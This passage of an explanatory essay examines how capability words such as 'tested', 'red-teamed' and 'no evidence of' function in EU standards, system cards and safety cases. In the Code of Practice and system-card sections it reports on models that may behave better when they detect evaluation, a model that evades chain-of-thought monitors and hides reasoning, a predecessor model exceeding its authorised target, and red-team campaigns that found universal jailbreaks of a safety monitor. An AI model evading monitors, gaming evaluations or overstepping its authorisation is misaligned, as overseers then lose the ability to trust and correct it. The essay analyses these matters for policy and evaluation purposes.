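The drawback of a compute threshold is that it doesn't directly measure capability, which is what lawmakers care about. If a better method lets a developer reach the same ability with half the compute, the model in the example drops to 6 × 10²⁴ operations and falls below the EU's threshold. Developers can also get more ability from a given amount of training compute by training a small model on a large one's outputs, or by letting a model write more intermediate text before it answers. In Kearns's results, model size, which is part of the compute formula, only partly explained benchmark scores.

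The EU allows for such errors in both directions. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose the relevant risks, and the Commission can designate a model below it. In California the threshold is part of the definition of a "frontier model", so crossing it is a yes-or-no matter. The Californian rule is more predictable, but it will be wrong more often as training methods improve, unless legislators keep revising it.

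### "Self-reasoning" in the EU Code of Practice

Once compute has identified a model, someone still has to ask what it can do, and capability words return. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists capabilities that can be sources of serious risk. Some name a harm fairly directly, such as offensive cyber capabilities, helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, and manipulating or deceiving people. Others are more general:

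- operating autonomously and learning new tasks
- planning, forecasting or strategising over long periods
- evading human oversight
- replicating or improving itself, and automating AI research
- using tools, handling several kinds of media and controlling physical systems
- "self-reasoning"

The drafters give examples of self-reasoning, such as a model reasoning about itself, its implementation or its environment, or knowing whether someone is evaluating it. Evaluators can test whether a model knows it is being evaluated by mixing test prompts with ordinary requests and asking it which is which. A model that does well could behave better under test than in use, which would weaken the evidence from every other test. The model may be recognizing test prompts only by their artificial style, which would be enough to cause this problem but would be very weak evidence that it reasons about itself.

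Developers who sign the Code have to consider these capabilities when they identify a model's risks. The list doesn't set a level at which any of them becomes unacceptable, so a developer can report that its model shows some self-reasoning without triggering a particular safeguard. Developers set the levels themselves in their safety frameworks.

### How a committee's definition gains legal force

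An international technical standard starts as a proposal to a committee of national bodies. Experts from those countries draft the text in a working group, circulate it for comment and revise it. Under ISO's rules a draft normally passes if two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. "Consensus" in these bodies does not require unanimity, only that no important group still opposes the text on a substantial point. A drafter can often reach consensus by choosing a word that each side accepts.

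The European process can give a technical standard legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes the steps. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, Europe's committees for general and electrotechnical standards, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the text. Commission officials attend meetings but do not draft. National members then comment and vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result. The Commission checks the published standard against the AI Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. It becomes a "harmonised standard", with a legal presumption of conformity, only after this last step.

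Under that presumption, an authority has to treat a company that follows the document as meeting the legal requirements the document covers, unless the authority can prove otherwise. If the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and a harmonised standard specifies how to measure and report accuracy, a company that follows the procedure no longer has to persuade the regulator that its accuracy is appropriate. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that it can interpret them, so a judge may still make the final decision on what a committee's term means.

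The standards are badly behind schedule. *AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing (Marcelin, 2025, updated in October 2026), reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The request covers ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, human oversight and risk management. The Commission's Joint Research Centre warned in 2024 that committee members were struggling to agree even on the scope of new documents. According to slides published by the Council of the EU, many of the experts who joined were new to drafting standards.

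In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a rule that lets a committee skip the final vote on a draft if national members approve it at the comment stage, known as the enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the drafters then hold any comments over for the next version. An unclear definition could therefore gain legal force before anyone deals with a member's objection to it.

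One document, EN 18286, has completed the whole route. It sets out how a company should run a quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for developing and monitoring AI. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal approval that closed on 11 June 2026, so the drafters seem not to have used the shortcut. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the standard took legal effect on 14 October. The British standards body BSI had already advertised it in July as "providing presumption of conformity", in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). A company that relied on that phrase over the summer would have been mistaken, because the Official Journal had not yet listed the standard.

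Compliance with EN 18286 also reveals little about any particular model, because a company can comply by having sound testing procedures, whatever score its product gets. As of October 2026, the standards on accuracy, robustness and the other requested areas were still in preparation, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. Developers of those models can follow the Code of Practice, but doing so does not give them a presumption of conformity.

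Lawmakers cited the missing documents when they postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months. Those for AI in regulated products such as machinery apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

A civil society organisation also complained about the drafting process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process* describes the complaint that CEN and CENELEC need not publish the names of drafters or the minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission had not ensured a balance of interests. The case record that accompanies the reply of the European Commission (2026) shows a finding of no maladministration on 25 November 2026. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's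 *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) nevertheless called for more openness. This matters for capability words because a court interpreting a definition years later may want to know what its drafters were trying to include.

JTC 21 is also preparing an overview of the key terms in its documents. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes it as purely informative, with no requirements or presumption of conformity. If two harmonised standards use "testing" differently, the overview of terms can only note the difference.

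### What "tested" means in technical documents

ISO's general series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, defines testing as any set of activities that helps people discover or evaluate properties of a product. The definition does not include a pass mark. Part 11, a 2020 report on AI, addresses how hard it is to know the correct output for a complex system. One way around this is to change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect and check the result, much as Højer would reword a question without changing its logic. The newer 42119 series applies these methods to current AI and includes a part on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

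ISO/IEC 22989 distinguishes verification from validation, which non-specialists often treat as synonyms. Verification is confirming with objective evidence that a system meets specified requirements, and validation is confirming that it meets the requirements for a particular intended use. A calculator that multiplies correctly can pass verification but fail validation for giving tax advice. The standard also uses "validation data" for the data developers use to compare candidate versions of a model, and "test data" for the separate data they use to assess the final one, so an engineer who says "we validated the model" may mean only that the team compared several versions and picked the best.

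The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the collective term "test, evaluation, verification and validation", or TEVV, and has borrowed ISO's definition of validation. It publishes drafts, takes comments and decides on the final text without a vote by countries. In July 2025 it outlined a text on TEVV that it hoped a standards body would take up. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* then invited comments until March 2026 on a draft, AI 800-2, which covers tests that software can run and score. The practices are voluntary and are meant to make results valid and reproducible.

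Other NIST work deals with how much a score can prove. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in the report AI 800-3, recommend a statistical model that separates a system's ability from the difficulty of each question. In a simple version, the chance p that a system answers a question correctly follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where a is the system's ability and d the question's difficulty. If a equals d, the system has an even chance. Keller and colleagues tried such methods on 22 models and three benchmarks, and NIST says that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A buyer could then see whether one product's lead over another is larger than chance would explain. NIST also started a programme in August 2026 that tests models on hidden data, as Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*,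 reports. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, which helps to keep test data separate in the way that ISO/IEC 22989 requires.

Red teaming is defined more loosely. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI describes exercises to find harmful behaviour and stress-test safeguards. A best-practice document from the international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), defines it as "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities" but excludes it from its scope, along with tests of AI agents. A developer could therefore follow that document completely without adversarially testing its model.

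### One model, six answers

In a fuller version of the earlier example, a company sells its model as a tax adviser after the model scores 90% on one mathematics benchmark. The company has also paid two people to spend a week trying to make the model give dangerous instructions, and all 400 of their attempts failed. The company set no targets in advance.

| Claim | What the claim requires | Does this model qualify? |
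|---|---|---|
| "Tested" (ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119) | Activities to discover or evaluate the product's properties | Yes, on both counts |
| "Assessed on test data" (ISO/IEC 22989) | Data kept apart from training and from the choice between versions | Only if the company kept the benchmark separate |
| "Verified" (ISO/IEC 22989) | Objective evidence that it meets specified requirements | No, because nobody specified any |
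| "Validated" (ISO/IEC 22989 and NIST) | Objective evidence that it meets the requirements for its intended use | No, because nobody checked its tax advice |
| "Red-teamed" (NAAIMES) | Adversarial probing to find vulnerabilities | Yes |
| "Tested" as a high-risk system (AI Act, Article 9) | Results compared with measures and thresholds set beforehand and suited to the intended purpose | No |

The AI Act would not normally treat tax advice as high-risk, so the last row shows only how much stricter a statute can be than the ISO definition of the same word. The Act also requires "adversarial testing" of the most powerful general-purpose models, but doesn't set a minimum number of hours or attempts.

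If the 400 failed attempts were independent and typical of what attackers try, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.75% (3/400, the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 similar attempts could expect to succeed seven or eight times. The company could still truthfully say "red-teamed", as could a rival whose testers made 40,000 attempts.

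The company could easily turn one of the "no" answers into a "yes" by writing down a requirement of 85% on the mathematics benchmark and presenting its existing result as objective evidence. ISO's definition of verification does not specify who must set the requirements or how demanding they must be. Article 9 is harder to satisfy this way because the thresholds must be set before testing and must suit the system's purpose. But the provider still chooses them, at least until a harmonised standard specifies more.

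### Should committees keep their definitions loose?

The best reason for loose wording is that makers of aircraft, medical devices and chatbots have to share the same vocabulary. "Objective evidence" can mean a crash test in one industry and a clinical trial in another. If a committee wrote a number of test questions into the definition of "testing", the number would probably be wrong for most of its members, and several countries would vote against the definition. Engineers who agree on the difference between verification and validation can at least discuss the right number for their own product.

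Loose wording also leaves room for new methods. ISO published its first report on testing AI in 2020, and a definition tied to the image classifiers of that time would have fitted today's systems badly. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave NIST new findings on how reliably AI agents work, a subject that hardly existed in 2020. NIST's next draft, AI 200-2, is more flexible still. It gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments, so they need not rely on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

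Vague terms make products hard to compare. Two companies that each design their own assessment can both report success, and a buyer will not know which did better or whether either checked the right thing. Vague terms also favour whoever applies them first, which is usually the developer. Loose wording has not made the European standards work fast either, since CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines.

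How much this matters depends on the document's legal effect. A dictionary such as ISO/IEC 22989 can define "verification" broadly, because a regulator or customer remains free to ask for more. But if a harmonised standard requires a company only to "test" for accuracy, a company with one weak benchmark run can claim the presumption of conformity, and an official has to prove that the run was not enough. The remaining European documents could keep the broad word and still require each company to state the intended use, the measure, the threshold and when it set them. This would let engineers choose their methods and give officials something definite to check.

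## What system cards claim and what their words commit developers to

Researchers were asking developers to document what a model was for and how they had measured it well before the AI Act did. Margaret Mitchell (not the Mitchell who criticised reading benchmarks) and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They intended it to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021).

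*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the nine fields of the original card. Developers were supposed to describe the model, its intended use, the data they trained and tested it on, and the measures they chose. They were also supposed to report results for each relevant "factor", such as the demographic group of the people in a photograph, and add any ethical concerns, warnings and advice. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that the field for intended use also covers out-of-scope uses that are easy to confuse with the intended ones. To fill in that field, the company that tested its model on mathematics and sold it as a tax adviser would have had to decide whether tax advice was an intended use or out of scope.

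"Model Cards for Model Reporting" included two sample cards, for models that detect smiles and toxic comments. Each model did one job, so a reader could compare that job with the test. Developers of general-purpose models have to use broader words because their models have no single job.

### From two pages to 210

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Its 210 pages include scores for legal and office work, which are useful to buyers, and findings for safety researchers on how the model behaves in settings that appear unmonitored. The card is also written for regulators, since Anthropic links its testing to a compliance framework that covers California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. Google divides this material between two kinds of document. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model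 Card* (2026) describes the company's model cards as "essential information", while risk assessments appear in longer publications such as the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the cards are also long because much of the content has to be there "in case something goes wrong".

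Developers were less consistent in 2025. Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. On 2 April 2025, it said its new Gemini 2.5 Pro had undergone "pre-release testing", but a week later it had still not published a card (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI used a capability word to decide whether to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. Fortune reported in a later article that the company chose not to publish one because the model was "not a frontier model".

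### "State-of-the-art reasoning"

Developers reuse a few sentence forms, and the most common one praises the model. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025) credits the model with "advanced reasoning" that enables "new state-of-the-art performance" on benchmarks. Anthropic mentions a "new state-of-the-art on several third-party benchmarks" in its September 2026 card and lists "reasoning" among the improvements on its next launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI claims the state of the art in six fields on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, and calls the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned".

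"State-of-the-art" means that a model had the highest known score on some benchmark on some date. A higher score, published earlier and obtained under the same conditions, would make the claim false. But conditions often differ. Anthropic generally takes its rivals' scores from their publications or from public leaderboards. It warns that its results on one security benchmark, which it ran with safeguards off, may not be comparable with leaderboard entries. Scores can also be wrong. OpenAI misconfigured a health benchmark and corrected GPT-6 Astra's results 19 days after it published the system card.

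A claim of "reasoning" is much harder to refute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the word in the engineer's sense, meaning that the model writes intermediate text before it answers, so a critic would have to show that it writes none. The claim doesn't commit the developer to any level of performance in the intended use, so the reader has to find out which benchmark the praise is based on and whether it is relevant to that use.

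### "We are treating this model as High"

Other recurring sentences report a decision under a safety framework. OpenAI's framework rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical, and each rating requires safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes a coding agent as the company's first launch "treated as" High in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines High as removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level, but "cannot rule out the possibility".

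OpenAI had run three kinds of test. The model matched its predecessor on a set of professional-level security puzzles and slightly beat it on finding and exploiting flaws in web applications (90% against 87%). In simulated attacks on whole networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios against the predecessor's 8. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries. OpenAI considers good results on all three kinds of test necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might have disrupted the attack. The model solved none of the realistic multi-stage scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security company.

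"We are treating this model as High" describes OpenAI's conduct, and would be false if OpenAI had not applied the safeguards, whatever the model could do. "We cannot rule out" describes OpenAI's evidence. A clear failure on one of the three tests would have made it false, because OpenAI had ruled out High capability in earlier models on that basis. The two statements put the burden of proof on whoever says the model is below the threshold, usually the developer, which would prefer to build fewer safeguards.

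In the same card, OpenAI also makes the riskier claim that it *can* rule out High for AI self-improvement, a level it equates with a capable mid-career research engineer. Showing the model doing that engineer's job would refute the claim. OpenAI is just as direct about cybersecurity in the GPT-6 Astra card, where it writes that the model "meets" the Critical threshold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model's successor the same Critical rating in November and also rated it High for self-improvement.

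Developers sometimes vary the strength of their wording. Anthropic uses the label "CB-1" for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The summary of its September card gives Anthropic's judgment that the model "has" CB-1 capabilities. Later in the card, Anthropic says that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them and that it is difficult to be fully confident about any model. It then concludes from automated tests that the model "may cross" the threshold. The safeguards are the same in each case, but a lawyer could quote the first wording as an admission or the last as a denial.

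A developer can also respond to doubts about a test by making no finding. When Anthropic tested whether its model could run online influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons to doubt the score, but OpenAI had similar doubts about its security tests and raised the rating as a precaution.

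A developer's judgement that a model has not crossed a capability threshold is easier to challenge when the threshold includes a number. Anthropic gives two reasons why Mythos 5.1 does not cross its threshold for automating research: the model is not close to replacing the company's researchers, and AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. Google's heading on the same subject, "no significant end-to-end acceleration", does not specify how much acceleration would be significant. In November, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the evaluation organisation METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times inside Anthropic, and possibly up to 3. He could make this objection only because Anthropic had given a figure to compare with METR's. He agreed with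 Anthropic's decision on biology, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher score would have changed it.

### "No evidence of"

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. It defines a critical jailbreak on a highly capable model as one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective for many different tasks. Anthropic's statement would therefore still be true if testers found a jailbreak that worked for many tasks but was hard to discover.

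Anthropic's statement also describes only a search up to a certain date. If someone found a critical jailbreak a week later, the statement would still be true, but the claim "no critical jailbreak exists" would have been false all along. The burden of proof therefore shifts to whoever suspects a problem, who usually has less access than the developer.

How much the sentence is worth depends on the quality of the search. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a probability p that a serious jailbreak exists, and that testers would find it with probability d if it did. If they find nothing, the buyer's new probability should be

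p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If there is a 50% chance that a jailbreak exists, a failed search that had a 20% chance of finding it lowers that probability only to 44%. A failed search that had a 90% chance of finding it lowers the probability to 9%. A developer could truthfully report "no evidence" of a jailbreak after either search.

Anthropic gives readers some basis for estimating d. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1, sent more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests. It reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that four had ended in a working exploit, none of which Fable 5.1 had produced alone. A second company, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could use as a weapon. A third, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker and got useful information from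 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

Searches for some dangers become less reliable as models become more capable. OpenAI writes that it has "not seen evidence" that GPT-6 Astra conceals hidden reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. An ability to hide things lowers d, so the same clean result is weaker evidence about Astra than about an older model. The GPT-5.3-Codex card offers even weaker evidence, because OpenAI had no evidence of "long-range autonomy" but also no robust test for it.

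OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra uses a clean test result as a selling point. In a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target, OpenAI reports a rate of 0% for Astra and 48% for its predecessor without production safeguards, and tells customers that they can delegate "with greater confidence". Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caveat to it that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Both statements can be true, but a customer who reads only the launch page will miss the caveat.

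### What "tested" meant for GPT-5.3-Codex

In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI says it "carried out extensive red teaming and other tests" of its defences against misuse for cyberattacks, and it publishes enough detail to show what that phrase covers.

| Testers | What they tested | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teamers, first campaign | Whether a single jailbreak could get past the monitor on six harmful requests | 1,375 hours | 6 complete universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones |
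| Red teamers, second campaign | Whether the monitor caught everything that OpenAI's policy prohibits | 2,151 hours | 132 confirmed missed detections |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | A model with the monitor switched on | About 10 hours | 1 universal jailbreak |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | What the model can do in cybersecurity | Automated tests and in-house experts | Previously unknown software bugs |

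The two campaigns took 3,526 hours, almost two years of work for one person, so "extensive" is fair. But the word describes only the effort, and it would be equally true if the red teamers had found no jailbreaks or sixty.

"Tested" also doesn't specify which system was tested. The campaigns focused on the monitor, one part of OpenAI's safeguards, which is a separate AI model that reads prompts and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The red teamers used it with earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2-Thinking in December 2025 and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex in January. OpenAI expects that using the newer model would probably not change the results significantly. Even so, marketing copy could easily make the mistake of saying "we red-teamed GPT-5.3-Codex for 3,526 hours", which would be false because the campaigns used earlier models.

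OpenAI concluded that the monitor still needed hardening, but that the campaigns demonstrated "a high level of effort necessary to bypass this component". The first campaign averaged about 229 hours per complete universal jailbreak, while AISI needed about 10. OpenAI noticed that skilled groups succeeded sooner, while less skilled ones spent longer and found nothing. An average over both kinds of group is a poor guide to how long a skilled attacker would need, and adding hours by unskilled testers would raise it and make the safeguards look stronger.

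AISI's jailbreak was not reliable. It achieved a score of 0.778 on a measure called pass@200, which means that for about 78% of the harmful requests, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance q of success, then

1 − (1 − q)²⁰⁰ = 0.778

and q is about 0.75%. Someone who needed dozens of attempts for each request would give OpenAI's account-level monitoring many chances to notice. OpenAI relies partly on this when it argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, along with the difficulty of finding jailbreaks and its ability to fix them quickly. It decided that the six jailbreaks were no reason to delay the launch and promised to remedy them. The decision may well have been right, but a reader can judge it only from the results, which the word "tested" leaves out.

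### Testing by governments and other outsiders

Before GPT-5.3-Codex's release, Britain's AISI got past the model's safeguards, and America's CAISI measured the model's abilities and used it to find bugs. A company could also say, truthfully, that both governments tested the model before release, and many buyers would take that as an endorsement. But neither test was pass-or-fail, and neither body's result amounts to permission to release the model.

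Tests also vary in how independent they are of the developer. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card itself. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) received access to the model and some information from Anthropic, but no payment. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR published these terms next to its findings, so readers can take them into account, which they could not do from the phrase "externally tested" alone.

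Comparisons between cards are risky for the same reasons. OpenAI's two campaigns lasted nearly 48 times as long as Trajectory Labs' work for Anthropic and found six universal jailbreaks, while Trajectory Labs found none. A buyer can't conclude from this that OpenAI tested more thoroughly or that Anthropic's product is safer, because one set of testers attacked a single monitor and the other a product's safeguards, on different tasks and with different definitions of success.

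### Better reporting and the case for hedged wording

Some researchers want developers to follow a common format. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., August 2025) proposes 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and gives examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade a system card. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because many reports did not give third parties enough information to judge the quality of the tests.

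*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM criteria to three developers' reports from spring 2025. The reports predate STREAM, so the results are a baseline for later cards rather than a measure of compliance.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic use a virology test on which human experts average about 22%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. A model that refuses to answer dangerous questions will look less capable than it is, so the way a developer handles refusals changes what a score means. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, while Anthropic took several of its scores from a version of the model trained without refusals.

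STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so it would not have applied to the 3,526 hours of cybersecurity red teaming. An equivalent for red teaming could cover which model version the testers attacked, which safeguards were on, how skilled the testers were, what counted as a success and how many successes they had. OpenAI disclosed most of this voluntarily. Its newest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), also separates the tests that inform each rating from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results could have affected it.

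Better reporting would not remove the hedges, and developers have a reasonable case for keeping them. In its report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is little data on catastrophes that have not happened, but it still uses them to decide which dangers to study first. A developer that had to answer yes or no might also answer no until somebody proved otherwise. OpenAI's hedge instead led it to strengthen its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra when it decided that the model "might" reach Critical, before it was ready to write "meets".

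Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's threshold decisions "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well. His criticism applies less to the hedge "We cannot rule out High", which came with three named tests, a history of models that had failed at least one of them, and safeguards tied to the answer. In September, Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The change was candid, but the summary attaches no probability to either word, so an outsider can't tell how much the estimate rose.

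## How threshold words carry the argument in a safety case

Developers publish test results in system cards, but someone still has to explain why those results show that a model is safe enough to release. Companies in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where a failure can kill people give this kind of explanation in a safety case, which has three parts. The claim is the conclusion the company wants others to accept, such as that a model is safe enough to release with its present safeguards. The evidence includes test results, incident records and expert opinion. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, and in AI it often depends on a capability word.

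### How an inability argument works

An inability argument is a safety argument that a system lacks the capability needed to cause a given harm. If it succeeds, the developer needs no safeguards against that harm. It has four steps:

1. Harm H needs capability C.
2. If the model had C, test T would show it.
3. The model failed T.
4. So the model cannot cause H.

The argument's weak point is that the meaning of C can change between steps. In step 1, C is whatever ability would be enough to cause the harm, while in step 2 it is whatever ability the test detects. If these are different abilities, C₁ and C₂, the conclusion may not follow even though every step sounds true.

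The argument works as long as every model with the dangerous ability (C₁) also has the tested ability (C₂), even if the two differ. This is the case when C₂ is an easier ability that C₁ depends on. Suppose causing a harm requires a model that can run a month-long research project, and the test consists of one-hour programming tasks. A model that can't do the tasks can't run the project, but one that passes might be able to, so the developer then needs a harder test. If the new test is harder than the harm requires, a model can fail it and still be dangerous. As models improve, they pass all the easier tests, and developers may start to rely on tests that are too hard.

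A developer could close the gap by defining C as "passes T". Step 2 is then true by definition, but step 1 becomes the claim that a model that fails T cannot cause the harm. Someone still has to show that, which is the problem of construct validity in another form.

Doubts about the steps also add up. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the probabilities that steps 1, 2 and 3 are wrong, the probability that all three are right is at least

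1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

Being 95% sure of each of the three steps guarantees only 85% confidence in the whole argument. To guarantee 99%, the doubts about the three steps must add up to no more than 1%. If the argument fails, the harm may not happen, but the developer has not ruled it out.

### Fallacies in real safety cases

Equivocation is a change in a term's meaning partway through an argument. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), which Greenwell, Knight and colleagues wrote for safety engineers with no training in logic, includes equivocation and vagueness among its 33 fallacies. It warns that different parts of a safety case may use a vague or ambiguous term with different meanings and lead the reader to a conclusion that doesn't follow.

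Before they drew up the list, two of the researchers looked for bad reasoning in three real safety cases. The first supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The second covered a radioactive waste store in Swiss clay, and the third, a preliminary study, covered all of Europe's airspace. The two researchers found 29 fallacies in the first, 2 in the second and 14 in the third. Of these 45 fallacies, 10 were cases of misleading language.

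One passage in the first safety case gave four premises for the claim that there was enough evidence of a valid design for flight crew training. Three of them were only statements that somebody had specified parts of the training programme. A fully specified programme can still be a bad one, so those three premises did not support the claim. The argument in the third case was that the airspace was safe because each region followed its safety rules. This left out what could happen when one region's controllers handed an aircraft to the next. Greenwell and colleagues call this "fallacious composition".

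The reviewers had trouble agreeing on which words were misleading. In the first safety case, each marked two passages for ambiguous language, with none in common, so their counts are rough. They also chose cases that non-specialists could follow and judged only the reasoning, so the counts don't measure how dangerous the airspace plans or the waste store were. But the exercise suggests that even trained reviewers can miss an ambiguous word in an argument of a few pages.

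Two other entries on the list apply directly to AI. A circular definition defines a key term so that the claim becomes trivially true, which can happen when a developer defines a capability as passing a particular test. "Arguing from ignorance" means supporting a claim only by the lack of evidence against it. A developer does this by citing "no evidence of" a danger after a poor search. Greenwell and colleagues make an exception when a sufficiently exhaustive search has found nothing.

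### Could Claude Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher?

Anthropic had to make an inability argument when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a capability threshold for AI that does AI research, which a model would cross if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic worried that such a model could speed up AI progress until the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk no longer worked. If a model crossed the threshold, the company would have to maintain a certain level of security and explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

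Anthropic had planned to rule this out with automated research tasks, but it reported that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores set in advance as the limit for a simple rule-out, and that most of the tests no longer provided useful evidence. Step 3 of the inability argument had therefore failed. This did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, because the tasks were short and a researcher's job also requires planning and judgement over weeks. Anthropic made a similar point, calling the threshold "very high" and saying that it required more than the ability to do most of a junior researcher's short tasks.

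Anthropic needed another test, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act on a task). Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

METR saw the survey questions, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 participants first chose another answer. Anthropic contacted those five and later explained that they had been forecasting "an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of them never gave a direct answer, and METR objected in the original version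 of its review that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". METR suggested saying that, after follow-up, fifteen participants put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered.

The respondents worked at the company and knew what its entry-level researchers did. If some of them still had a different threshold in mind, the words were ambiguous even to experts. The word "modest" also mattered, because some respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. In one automated test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published later in February, left out "modest" when it described the survey. METR said this omission slightly overstated the result.

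### METR's review

In the Risk Report, Anthropic argued from the survey to the conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". The capability changes along the way:

| Step | Anthropic's argument | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm needs C | A catastrophe of this kind needs a model that can automate research in key fields | Fully automate the activities that research requires |
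| 2. A test would show C | Staff would recognise such a model | Replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, with modest improvements |
| 3. The model failed | No participant thought the model met the threshold | Have at least a 50% chance of doing so |
| 4. No harm | The risk is very low | |

Moving from the first row to the second is reasonable within AI research, since a model that could automate the whole field could presumably replace a junior researcher. Anthropic also used AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but said it needed its own argument.

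The move to the third row is much weaker. Someone who saw a 1% chance and someone who saw a 49% chance would have ticked the same box. If all 16 had believed Opus 4.6 had a 40% chance of replacing a junior colleague, Anthropic could have reported the same result, though few people would call a 40% chance very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

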